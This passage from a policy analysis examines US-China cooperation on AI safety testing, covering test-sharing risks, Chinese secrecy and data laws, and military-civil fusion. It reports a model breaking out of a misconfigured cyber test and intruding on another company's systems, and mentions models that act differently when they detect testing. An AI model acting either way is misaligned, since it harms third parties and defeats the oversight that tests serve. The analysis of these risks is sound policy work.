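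Chinese open-weight models would be the obvious choice for this comparison, because both countries can run them. However, the White House told major developers that its programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The NSA could still test them, but it might have no official decision to compare with a Chinese one. American allies outside the process do not know the details either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so China is unlikely to be told first.

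American and Chinese officials could more easily compare their procedures for handling the threshold, including who decides, how long a review takes and what a developer has to do after a model crosses it. This would help each side know whom to call if a dangerous model was about to appear, though it would not show which country was stricter.

### What a test reveals

Opponents of sharing tests with China argue that tests reveal what a model can do, that methods for finding dangerous abilities also help to build them, and that China would gain more than it gave. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined similar fears across four areas of research and concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI systems than on infrastructure or evaluations. The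 paper did not weigh the benefits of cooperation, so its ranking cannot show whether an exchange is worth its risks. It was also written a year before Mythos made the cyber risks much more pressing.

A test method reveals nothing about a particular model until someone runs the test. An American who explained how to score a network exercise would show Chinese testers what Americans look for, and perhaps what they overlook, but not how well an American model performs.

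Test results reveal a model's abilities. Beijing might learn little from a bare score for a released model whose developer has already published similar scores, but it would learn more from a score for an unreleased model.

Giving testers access to a model reveals the most, because they can keep asking new questions. It also creates a danger unrelated to spying. Nolan describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a cyber test after Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured the environment. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. If a Chinese team had been running that test, American officials would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

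### When a test helps to build the ability

Bucknall and colleagues think evaluations are unlikely to advance AI directly, because they measure a model without improving it. But they identify two ways a method could help a rival. A developer who wants a dangerous ability can use the test score to see which changes to the model are working. Testers also use elicitation techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and these can be useful outside the test. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products.

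The problem is most serious for biological-weapons tests. Experts write tasks about the steps where a beginner is most likely to fail, along with an answer key. Removing the answers before sharing the test would make it harder to train a model on it, but someone planning a weapon could still learn from the tasks alone which steps to concentrate on.

A published formula for the uncertainty of a score carries almost none of this risk. If a model completes a task in 6 of 10 attempts, its measured success rate is 0.6 and the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the standard error falls to about 0.05 and the range narrows to 50–70 per cent.

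The formula is the same whether the task is a cyberattack or a spelling test, so nobody could learn from it how to attack anything. Agreeing on it would still be useful, because a government that runs ten attempts and one that runs a hundred could reach very different conclusions about the same model. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of work the science of evaluations and see less risk in it than in tests of specific dangerous abilities.

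Most cyber tests fall between these two cases. The software for running them is fairly safe to share, and Bucknall and colleagues include UK AISI's Inspect in that category. The tasks are riskier to share. American officials evidently accept a distinction like this, because NIST's testing centre published its draft guide to measuring uplift while the NSA kept its benchmark secret.

The log of a successful attack contains a lot of material a developer could train on, and a tester with access to the model could collect many such logs. Under the limits used in the Kimi K3 test, ten attempts could produce up to a billion tokens of logs, including the text the model read. Logs like these would be very useful to a Chinese laboratory that wanted to distil an American model's hacking skill.

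The host could reduce this danger by running the test itself and returning only the score, but the visitor would then have to trust the host. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. In a more developed version, a Chinese tester might submit questions that the American company could not read and receive a score without seeing the model's answers. Both sides would still need to trust the environment, and a rival that helped build it might hide a backdoor in it.

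### Who would gain more

American officials have the best reason to expect an unequal exchange when cooperation involves access to models. Most of China's leading models are free to download, so China has little to offer in return.

Exchanging test results would be more balanced. Neither government can see what the other country's developers have found in their unreleased models, so each would have to decide whether receiving an early warning was worth giving one in return.

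The Americans might gain more than they expect from sharing testing methods. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing in several languages requires knowledge of each language and culture, which Chinese testers could supply for Chinese.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, without asking for an equal return. Bucknall and colleagues note that Americans benefited because an accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing a formula for scoring AI safety tests would also benefit Americans without revealing dangerous information. Sharing a detailed AI safety test about biological weapons would reveal such information, because the test could not be explained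 without it.

### Which fears would outlast the administration

The secrecy around the voluntary framework comes mostly from the Trump administration. A later president could publish the framework without exposing the benchmark, and could give NIST a formal say in which models the government designates. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight under civilian leadership. Chinese civilian agencies might find such a system easier to deal with, though its American staff would still need permission to discuss anything the NSA had classified.

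American testers were more open about American models under Biden. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint report on their tests of OpenAI's o1. But o1 was far less capable than the models of 2026, so a Democratic president might also hesitate to publish a full account of what they can do.

Classified testing itself has support from both parties. Biden's memorandum of October 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, instructed the NSA to develop classified tests of whether AI models could assist cyberattacks. The Energy Department's classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks also began under Biden. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with one that orders the government to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

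A change of president would not remove the fear that a test could expose how the United States attacks and defends networks. A president can declassify such a test, but would probably first ask the NSA how much harm that would do, and the agency has little to gain from an exchange with Beijing.

The fear of distillation depends more on which country's models are ahead. Politicians of either party are likely to resent Chinese copying while American models lead. If Chinese models caught up, their developers would have less to copy, and American companies might be tempted to distil Chinese models.

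Americans fear that a test of a dangerous ability could be used to teach that ability. This fear comes from the technology and would remain even if relations with China really improved. If an American test of biological-weapons skill were stored on a server in Beijing, a criminal or a third country could steal it. American testers would have to consider the same risk before sending the test to London.

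## Chinese secrecy and divided authority

A Chinese tester who wanted to send a result to the American centre would also need permission, and might struggle to find out who could grant it. Several broadly worded Chinese laws could keep the result in the country, and officials have a lot of discretion over what those laws cover.

### State secrets and work secrets

China's main secrecy law dates from 1988. The standing committee of the national legislature revised it in 2010 and again in February 2024, and the current version took effect that May. Under Article 13, officials must classify information on certain subjects if a leak could harm national security or interests. LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) lists these subjects, which include "secrets concerning science and technology" and anything else the national secrecy office designates.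 A finding that a Chinese model can help design a pathogen could qualify, as could a method for bypassing the model's safeguards.

The organisation that produces information normally decides first whether it is secret. According to the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), the employee who handles a document proposes whether to classify it, and a designated superior decides (Article 16). An organisation that thinks the decision belongs to a higher body must protect the information first and then ask for a decision (Article 17). If it is unclear whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy office decides (Article 25). Officials must publish the detailed lists of secret matters, but only to those concerned (Article 15), so a foreign partner may never see the rule that blocks an exchange.

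Article 58 of the law provides for sanctions against officials who fail to classify a secret, or who classify something that should be open, if serious consequences follow. But a leaked result is more likely than a withheld one to have noticeable consequences, so a cautious official will probably withhold results.

Article 64 of the State Secrets Law extends protection to "work secrets", unclassified information that an agency produces or obtains in its work. An October 2023 draft covered only information whose leak would cause specified harms, for example to national security or the public interest. The final law requires only "certain adverse effects" and leaves the details to separate rules. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, expects this vagueness to encourage self-censorship. The security assessments that AI developers submit to the Cyberspace Administration could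 easily count as work secrets.

The law still leaves organisations a way to share state secrets with foreign partners. The 2010 version required approval from the responsible central or provincial department and a confidentiality agreement signed by the partner. Article 37 now refers to other national rules instead. Article 13 also covers secrets that China has promised another country to keep, so Chinese officials could classify an American test result they received in confidence. That would make a public leak less likely, but it would not stop the Chinese government from using the result.

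Private developers may be freer than state-linked testers to publish test results. According to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, the 2024 changes to the state secrets law mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. The same organisations must review information before publishing it (Article 35). A start-up that has never handled state secrets can probably publish a model and its test scores without such a review, while a government laboratory that tested the same model could not.

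### Espionage, data and software flaws

A tester who misjudges what is secret could face an espionage charge. Article 4 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) covers illegally supplying state secrets, intelligence, or other documents, data and objects that concern national security. The 2023 revision added the last category, so the information need not be classified. The law can also apply when the recipient is not a spy agency. Sharing information with official approval is legal, but the tester would want that approval in writing. The American centre would be an especially risky partner because its duties include developing tests with US intelligence agencies.

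The Data Security Law of 2021 applies to any record of information (Article 3), including test logs. Under Article 21, regions and ministries list the "important data" in their fields, and the state controls "core" data on national security more strictly. Anyone who sends important data abroad must follow rules from the cyberspace regulator and other departments (Article 31). According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the law, regulators can fine violators 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more and revoke their licences (Article 46). A biological test built on Chinese genetic records is more likely to count as important data than a score alone, which is unlikely to qualify unless a ministry has listed it.

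Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) noted that the law did not define the ban's precise scope. NIST does not enforce laws, but BIS, which is in the same department, enforces export controls. A Chinese laboratory's lawyer would want to know whether NIST might pass test results to BIS.

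The cyberspace regulator would probably ask a developer before handing over the developer's assessment, because Article 38 requires state agencies to keep confidential the commercial secrets they learn in their work. An official who favoured an exchange could cite Article 11, which commits the state to international cooperation on data security.

Cyber tests raise a further problem because a capable model may find previously unknown software flaws. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) describes rules that require the maker of a network product to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry within two days. Article 9 of those rules also forbids giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese tester therefore could not send NIST the log of an attack that used such a flaw until the flaw was public. American testers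 also have a reason not to warn a Chinese company about a flaw in its product, since the company would have to report it to the ministry within two days.

### Export limits on Chinese models

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The draft would do the same for AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

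The draft would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An API lets a customer's software send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so foreign testers could keep querying Chinese models remotely. The American order of June 2026 was stricter on this point, as it stopped foreigners from using Fable and Mythos even over the internet.

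Testers learn less this way than from a model's weights, as the American and British institutes found with Kimi K3. Beijing has been considering limits on the weights too. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance and discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, open and closed, including some not yet released. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials might stop foreigners from downloading the weights but still allow online access.

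Under such limits, Washington would have to ask for access that it now gets without giving anything in return, and China could request access to a model such as Mythos in exchange.

The Chinese ministries justified the October draft by citing the risk of "misuse and abuse" of the technologies (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Analysts quoted by Global Times said that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and that companies could still export restricted items if they followed the rules. These reasons are much like the American ones for controlling chips. In Washington in September, Xi had urged the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse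 of AI, so Beijing has used the same worry to justify both cooperation and restriction.

The table shows how these laws would probably apply to what a Chinese organisation might share, assuming that the October draft takes effect unchanged.

| What would leave China | Main legal question | Who would probably have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| A published method or score | None | Nobody |
| An unpublished score from a state-linked laboratory | Is it a state secret or a work secret? | The laboratory and the body above it |
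| A developer's security assessment | Does it contain commercial or work secrets? | The developer and the cyberspace regulator |
| The log of an attack that used an unknown software flaw | Is the flaw public yet? | The industry ministry, and perhaps the security services |
| Remote use of a released model | None under the export draft | The developer |
| The weights of an advanced model | Does the model contain restricted technology? | The developer and the Commerce Ministry |

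### Travel limits and pressure on companies

Some of the tightest limits on Chinese researchers do not appear in any published law. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials reportedly feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, and that the United States might detain executives as leverage. DeepSeek's staff began surrendering their passports at about the same time.

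The limits seem to have spread in 2026. Less than two weeks after Trump left Beijing, Bloomberg reported that people doing "advanced AI work" at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* adds that the restrictions cover founders and executives as well as researchers. It also describes outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, that restrict sending technical staff across borders.

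Reports of limits on engineers' foreign travel rely on unnamed sources, but two newspapers described similar restrictions more than a year apart. The legal basis is unclear. Article 45 of the State Secrets Law requires people whose jobs involve state secrets to get approval before going abroad, but it does not clearly apply to an engineer at a private company who has never seen a state secret. If the limits are informal, officials could lift them quickly, but an engineer who is refused permission may have no rule to cite in challenging the decision.

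Americans can avoid a Chinese travel limit by going to China. China Focus reports that in March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how each country regulates frontier AI. They met before the wider travel limits became public, and their hosts were academics, so the meeting does not show that a company's testers could do the same.

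Chinese officials also intervene in companies' dealings abroad. Asia Society notes that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has been involved in cases where Chinese AI companies restructured overseas. A company that has seen this would probably consult officials before agreeing to a test by a foreign government, even if no law required it to.

### What Chinese developers test and publish

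The Chinese government requires more testing than the American one. Sheehan describes a system of compulsory registration and testing that regulators first used to control what AI spread online. They have since extended their rules to companion chatbots, AI agents and labels for AI-generated content. Research on the dangers of frontier models is newer in China. A developer's official file may therefore contain much about forbidden political content and little about hacking or pathogens.

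Developers send these results to the regulator, and only some publish tests of their own. The *Nature* version of DeepSeek's R1 paper included a safety evaluation. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Z.ai went further by publicly warning about the hacking skills of its own model, GLM-5.3, before release. These cases show that Chinese law does not forbid all such disclosure, though they do not show how common it is.

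Chinese testers could also discuss whether the published American and British scores for Chinese models seem right, without disclosing their own results. Under Chinese law, this might be the easiest conversation to start with, though a tester might still hesitate to confirm a foreign government's criticism of a Chinese company.

### Who could speak for China

CnAISDA, the network that represents China in safety exchanges, has no power to commit the Chinese government, though it seems the natural partner for the American centre. Its backers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, unveiled it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and CAICT, a government-linked research academy, none of which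 decides whether a company may release a model.

CnAISDA has good relations with the leading Chinese developers, but Asia Society finds no sign that CnAISDA's testers work as closely with them as the American centre does with American companies. China Focus adds that members' closeness to the state gives them influence in Beijing but makes Western researchers wonder whose views they are hearing. An American partner might not mind this if the aim were to reach the Chinese government, but it would matter more if the two sides disagreed about a test result and wanted an independent opinion.

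The Cyberspace Administration has more power, because companies get permission to launch generative AI services mainly by registering with it. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. An American official who shared test methods with Zhuang would have to explain to Congress why the United States was helping China's chief internet censor. However, a warning from the agency's experts could reach Xi quickly, because his chief of staff, Cai Qi, has a post on the party commission above the agency.

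Other ministries would have claims on the subject too:

- The industry ministry collects reports of software flaws, so it would expect a say in any common cyber test.
- The NDRC plans computing infrastructure and can step in when the Commerce Ministry handles a sensitive technology case.
- The public security ministry enforces network security rules in companies.
- The state security ministry would judge whether a foreign partner was gathering intelligence.

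The two security ministries would gain little from an exchange and would probably get the blame if it went wrong, so they have a reason to object. But neither has publicly explained its position on joint testing.

The Foreign Ministry cannot give these bodies orders because, according to Asia Society, it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff. It relies on outside experts such as Xue. If Chinese diplomats promised to share a test result, they would still have to persuade the agency that held it to release it.

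Vice-premier He Lifeng, who leads the talks with Bessent, has more authority, but not over everyone involved. According to Asia Society, another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science policy, and Cai has influence over the cyberspace regulator. An exchange of test methods could therefore need the support of three senior leaders before the security ministries gave their views. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design", because agencies with overlapping roles check one another, and thinks this pattern has strengthened since the last party congress in 2022.

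The United States has done little to find out how well the Chinese system could respond. Asia Society reports that US officials, including those from the testing centre, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, even when attending the same conferences. Requesting one specific result would reveal more about who can approve such a request than an organisation chart of the ministries would. The make-up of the Chinese delegation would be another clue. Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations.

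### Why Beijing is wary

Chinese officials seldom discuss foreign testing, but their laws and speeches suggest why they would be cautious. The State Secrets Law and the Data Security Law both refer to an "overall" or "holistic" concept of national security, which covers the economy, technology and data as well as defence. Under that concept, a foreign test that found a way past a Chinese model's safeguards would expose a weakness in national security. The United States classified its cyber benchmark for much the same reason. American officials have also used published tests of Chinese models to promote American ones, which gives Beijing little reason to volunteer more results.

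Another objection is that early rules could favour whoever is ahead when they are written. In July 2026 Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that he promised to help poorer countries develop AI and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". If the United States wrote a safety test and persuaded other countries to require it, American developers would know the test best and Chinese developers would have to catch up. Bessent's talk of rolling out American practices to the world makes that fear reasonable.

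The objection may weaken as Chinese models improve. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15 per cent early in the year. Benchmark scores can hide larger gaps in particular skills, as the American centre found with DeepSeek. Still, if China expects to lead, it has less to fear from common tests and may want to write some itself.

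China prefers to develop rules in organisations where it has many supporters. It set out a plan for global AI governance in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025, and it works through the UN and WAICO. Chatham House counts all 29 founding members of WAICO, including Russia, as Global South countries. But at the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios of the White House rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, China Focus reports.

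This dispute need not prevent a bilateral exchange, because Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel two months after it launched WAICO. It would matter more if the two sides tried to turn a shared test into an international standard. China would probably want WAICO or the UN to adopt the standard, and the Trump administration would probably refuse. Testers could avoid the argument for a while by comparing methods without calling any of them a standard.

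### Signs of openness

Chinese leaders have repeatedly supported cooperation in general terms. Four days after the May summit, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries, as leading powers in AI, needed to work together on it (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In September Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more. These statements make it safer for Chinese officials to propose an exchange, but they do not specify what a laboratory may send.

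The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework is better evidence because the standards committee and the national computer emergency response centre wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which can keep an AI service off the market. That agency has thus endorsed a list of dangers that American testers would recognise. The framework does not commit China to share any findings, but the two sides could use it to choose what to discuss.

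Scholars have gone further than officials. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. Yao and Zhang Yaqin, another prominent Tsinghua scientist, have signed such statements. Tsinghua and Brookings also keep a joint glossary of AI terms, updated in January 2026. The glossary is modest but useful, because testers who define "autonomous" differently cannot compare their scores. None of these scholars can negotiate for China, though some advise people who can.

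In October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily covered a Brookings event where American experts named safety testing as one area where the two countries could start cooperating. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public. Sheehan suggested working on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Testers could discuss that problem without revealing secret results or giving anyone access to a model, so the work would fit both Chinese and American law. The coverage is only slight evidence of official interest, but it suggests that Beijing does not consider the subject off limits.

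### What Xi could change

Xi could remove some of these limits without a new law. He could let named researchers travel, send the regulators and security ministries to the AI dialogue, or choose one laboratory as the American centre's partner. Kyle Chan said the official dialogue mattered because it showed a "green light from the top in China". But general approval would not protect a laboratory director who sent the wrong file. An approved list of methods and results that testers may share would give more protection, and the secrecy law allows for one. Officials can adjust what counts as secret when circumstances change (Article 15), and official publication declassifies information (Article 20).

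The secrecy law itself would be much harder to loosen. It predates Xi's leadership by 24 years, and the 2010 version already required people with access to secrets to get permission to travel before he took power. The legislature's standing committee passed the law, so a ministry cannot override it. The 2024 revision wrote the party's leadership of secrecy work into Article 3. Ross notes that legislators approved that revision after two readings instead of the usual three, which suggests little open disagreement.

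Limits on exporting models may be easier to negotiate than secrecy about test results, because the two camps in the Chinese bureaucracy disagree about exports. Security officials may want to keep the best models at home, but developers gain users and influence by giving them away. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have had nearly a billion downloads, according to Chatham House. Few Chinese companies would gain anything by sending their test results to the US government, so security officials who want to keep the results secret face little opposition.

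The next party congress, due in autumn 2027, will probably change the people more than the rules. Xi will be 74 and has no obvious successor, so he may well stay. Party leaders have usually retired at 68, although Xi has made exceptions, and Cai will be 71 and He Lifeng 72. If He Lifeng leaves the party leadership, he would probably give up his government post in March 2028, and the American side would lose its main counterpart ten months before Trump's term ends. Officials who hope for promotion also have a reason to avoid risks before the congress, and sharing a test result with the United States would be an unusual risk.

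The congress could also make an exchange easier. If Xi put one leader in charge of both the AI talks and the cyberspace regulator, American testers would deal with someone who could approve an exchange and act on the results.

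## Military-civil fusion and the matching suspicion of American laboratories

Even if Xi put one leader in charge of exchanges, American officials would still worry that a test sent to a Chinese laboratory might end up with China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). They usually cite military-civil fusion when they raise this concern. Chinese officials have reason to worry about American laboratories in the same way, since several of them work for the Pentagon.

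### What military-civil fusion is

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, companies and research available to its armed forces, and military ones available to the civilian sector. It grew out of Deng Xiaoping's policy, begun in 1978, of encouraging military companies to make civilian goods. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* describes fusion as a move from combining the two sectors to integrating them fully. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, used the phrase in his 2007 report to the party congress. Xi announced in March 2015 that fusion would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified this a year later, according to NDU Press (2019). In January 2017 Xi set up a central commission to guide the work and took charge of it, according to War on the Rocks. The provinces then created their own commissions.

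The phrase "military-civil fusion" has almost vanished from official Chinese documents. Trump's first administration attacked the policy loudly and in 2020 cited it when restricting visas and investment. Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019, and the Five-Year Plans of 2021 and March 2026 do not mention it. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, argues that Beijing hid the policy instead of dropping it. The Communist Party's charter still named the policy after a 2022 revision, and some of its provincial offices have stayed open. A laboratory in Qingdao that works with the navy on undersea warfare removed the phrase from its name but kept operating.

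The Wire China (2024) found listed companies obscuring the name of a state fund that invests in technology with both civilian and military uses. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and the Building of China's Strategic Power*, describes a newer official goal, an "integrated national strategic system", which the same central commission oversees. This is good evidence that the organisation survives, though not that it works well. American officials therefore cannot clear a Chinese partner by searching its website for the phrase "military-civil fusion".

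### Buying, persuading and compelling

In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". He conflated several issues that have different implications for a tester.

Armies everywhere buy commercial technology, and the PLA would buy translation software from companies even without a fusion policy. The Wire China (2026) points out that the American armed forces have even bought robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that the Pentagon now says aids China's military. Fusion goes further because the state tries to change who supplies the army, for instance by opening military tenders to private companies and encouraging universities to work with weapons makers.

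The duty to help China's intelligence agencies comes from a different source, the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the agencies ask for that help. An agency could ask a Chinese laboratory for an unpublished American test and pass it on, and the laboratory could not tell its American partner. The law does not require laboratories to build weapons or give their models to the army.

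The intelligence law is the bigger problem for testers because it applies equally to laboratories that have never had a military contract.

Military-civil fusion seems to depend more on money than on compulsion. At least 3,789 organisations bid for the AI contracts that the PLA advertised and awarded in 2023 and 2024, and registered suppliers can receive subsidies. An army that could demand any company's technology would have less need for tenders. The Chinese government might well use compulsion in a war, so this evidence applies mainly to peacetime.

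### How far the policy reaches AI laboratories

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts, won by 1,560 organisations, for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. State-owned companies and research institutions with military ties took 11 of the top 15 places. However, 243 of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

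Where the notices gave a price, private companies' contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned companies. The biggest private supplier was iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company, with 20 contracts. Only five of the suppliers the team could locate were in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that the policy could have a particularly strong effect in new fields such as AI. The number of private suppliers partly supports her view. But state companies still win the largest contracts, even in AI, and McFaul and colleagues report that Beijing's efforts to open up military buying have had mixed success. They could not tell whether fusion had brought in the private companies or whether China just had more technology companies by then. Their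 data underestimate the total because they leave out classified contracts. An earlier CSET report, *Harnessed Lightning*, found only 343 AI contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020, though the two studies counted differently.

The best-known laboratories are harder to judge. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the purchasing records of the PLA and related organisations, a figure Reuters could not verify. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, later found dozens of documents in which the PLA requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. Other companies won the bids, such as Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware supplier that may work on classified projects.

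This shows that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, which is different from what the official claimed. A military contractor can download the models without asking DeepSeek, as American testers do. Evidence that DeepSeek's own staff had adapted a model for the PLA would be much more damaging, and the American government has not published any.

### The Pentagon's list

In 2021 Congress required the Pentagon, under section 1260H of the annual defence act, to list companies that China's military controls or that contribute to China's defence industry. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 names to the 1260H list and removed ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Alibaba and Baidu joined Tencent, so the list now includes three of China's most prominent AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

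The Pentagon's case against Alibaba rests on affiliation. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon linked the company to the body that manages state-owned assets, and to China's defence industry through the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba denied any relationship with the asset-management body. It said that every company in its business, including American ones in China, has to comply with the ministry's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate". Its spokesperson also denied that it was part of any military-civil fusion strategy (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, Global Times, 2026). If regulation by the ministry were enough, the Pentagon could list almost any Chinese AI developer, and the list would not help an American tester tell a military supplier from an ordinary company.

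American judges have doubted some of the listings. In August 2026 an appeals court found merit in drone maker DJI's complaint that the unclassified record did not support the Pentagon's conclusion, and told a lower court to reconsider. Another judge blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company. Zhang (2026) reports in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* that the Pentagon removed the company in November but kept the right to list it again. Baptista and Chen (2026) explain in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that Alibaba remains on the list, but a judge stopped the government from punishing contractors who share lobbyists with it.

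The listing bars Alibaba from Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, stops the Pentagon from buying its products through others. It does not forbid anyone to test a model with Alibaba, but an American testing company that hopes for Pentagon work might avoid Alibaba anyway. The listing quickly had effects beyond procurement. Alibaba dismissed dozens of its lobbyists after it was listed, a source told Baptista and Chen.

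### The same suspicion from Beijing

A Chinese official who wanted to argue that American laboratories serve the military would have plenty of material. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or up to $800 million in total. The PLA contracts with a known price in the CSET study totaled $535.5 million. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon may spend less than the maximum and both countries keep other contracts secret, but it shows how openly the leading American developers work for the armed forces.

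The testing also has military connections. The Energy Department agency that tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks also maintains American nuclear weapons. The NSA's director, who decides which models the June 2026 order covers, also leads the military's Cyber Command, which carries out cyberattacks as well as defending networks. Chinese officials could therefore suspect that an American request to compare cyber tests came from people who would use the results against China.

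The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, has also penalised an AI company for a reason unrelated to China. In early 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. Within a few months of that decision, the department also penalised another AI company for allegedly helping China's army.

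Chinese officials could take the dispute as proof that an American laboratory can refuse its own military or that the government punishes laboratories that do, and both are true. The difference from China is that Anthropic refused in public and could ask an independent court to protect it. No Chinese AI laboratory is known to have done the same.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Do the armed forces buy AI from private companies? | Yes, including from most of the leading developers | Yes, from hundreds of mostly small suppliers, though state companies win the largest contracts |
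| Can the state compel help? | Yes. Courts can order companies to hand over data, and the president can give defence orders priority | Yes. The intelligence law covers every organisation and citizen, and agencies need no court order to ask |
| Can a company refuse in public? | Yes, at a price, and it can sue | In theory, but there is no known case involving an AI laboratory |
| Can outsiders check? | Partly, through contracts, lawsuits and the press | Less, through some public tenders and company records |

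The American and Chinese militaries want similar things from AI, but the two countries differ much more in how a company can resist those demands. An American tester therefore has better reason to worry that a Chinese partner could not keep a promise of confidentiality. An American partner has probably announced that it works for the military, which gives a Chinese tester better reason to worry about existing military ties.

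### A university tester with defence funding

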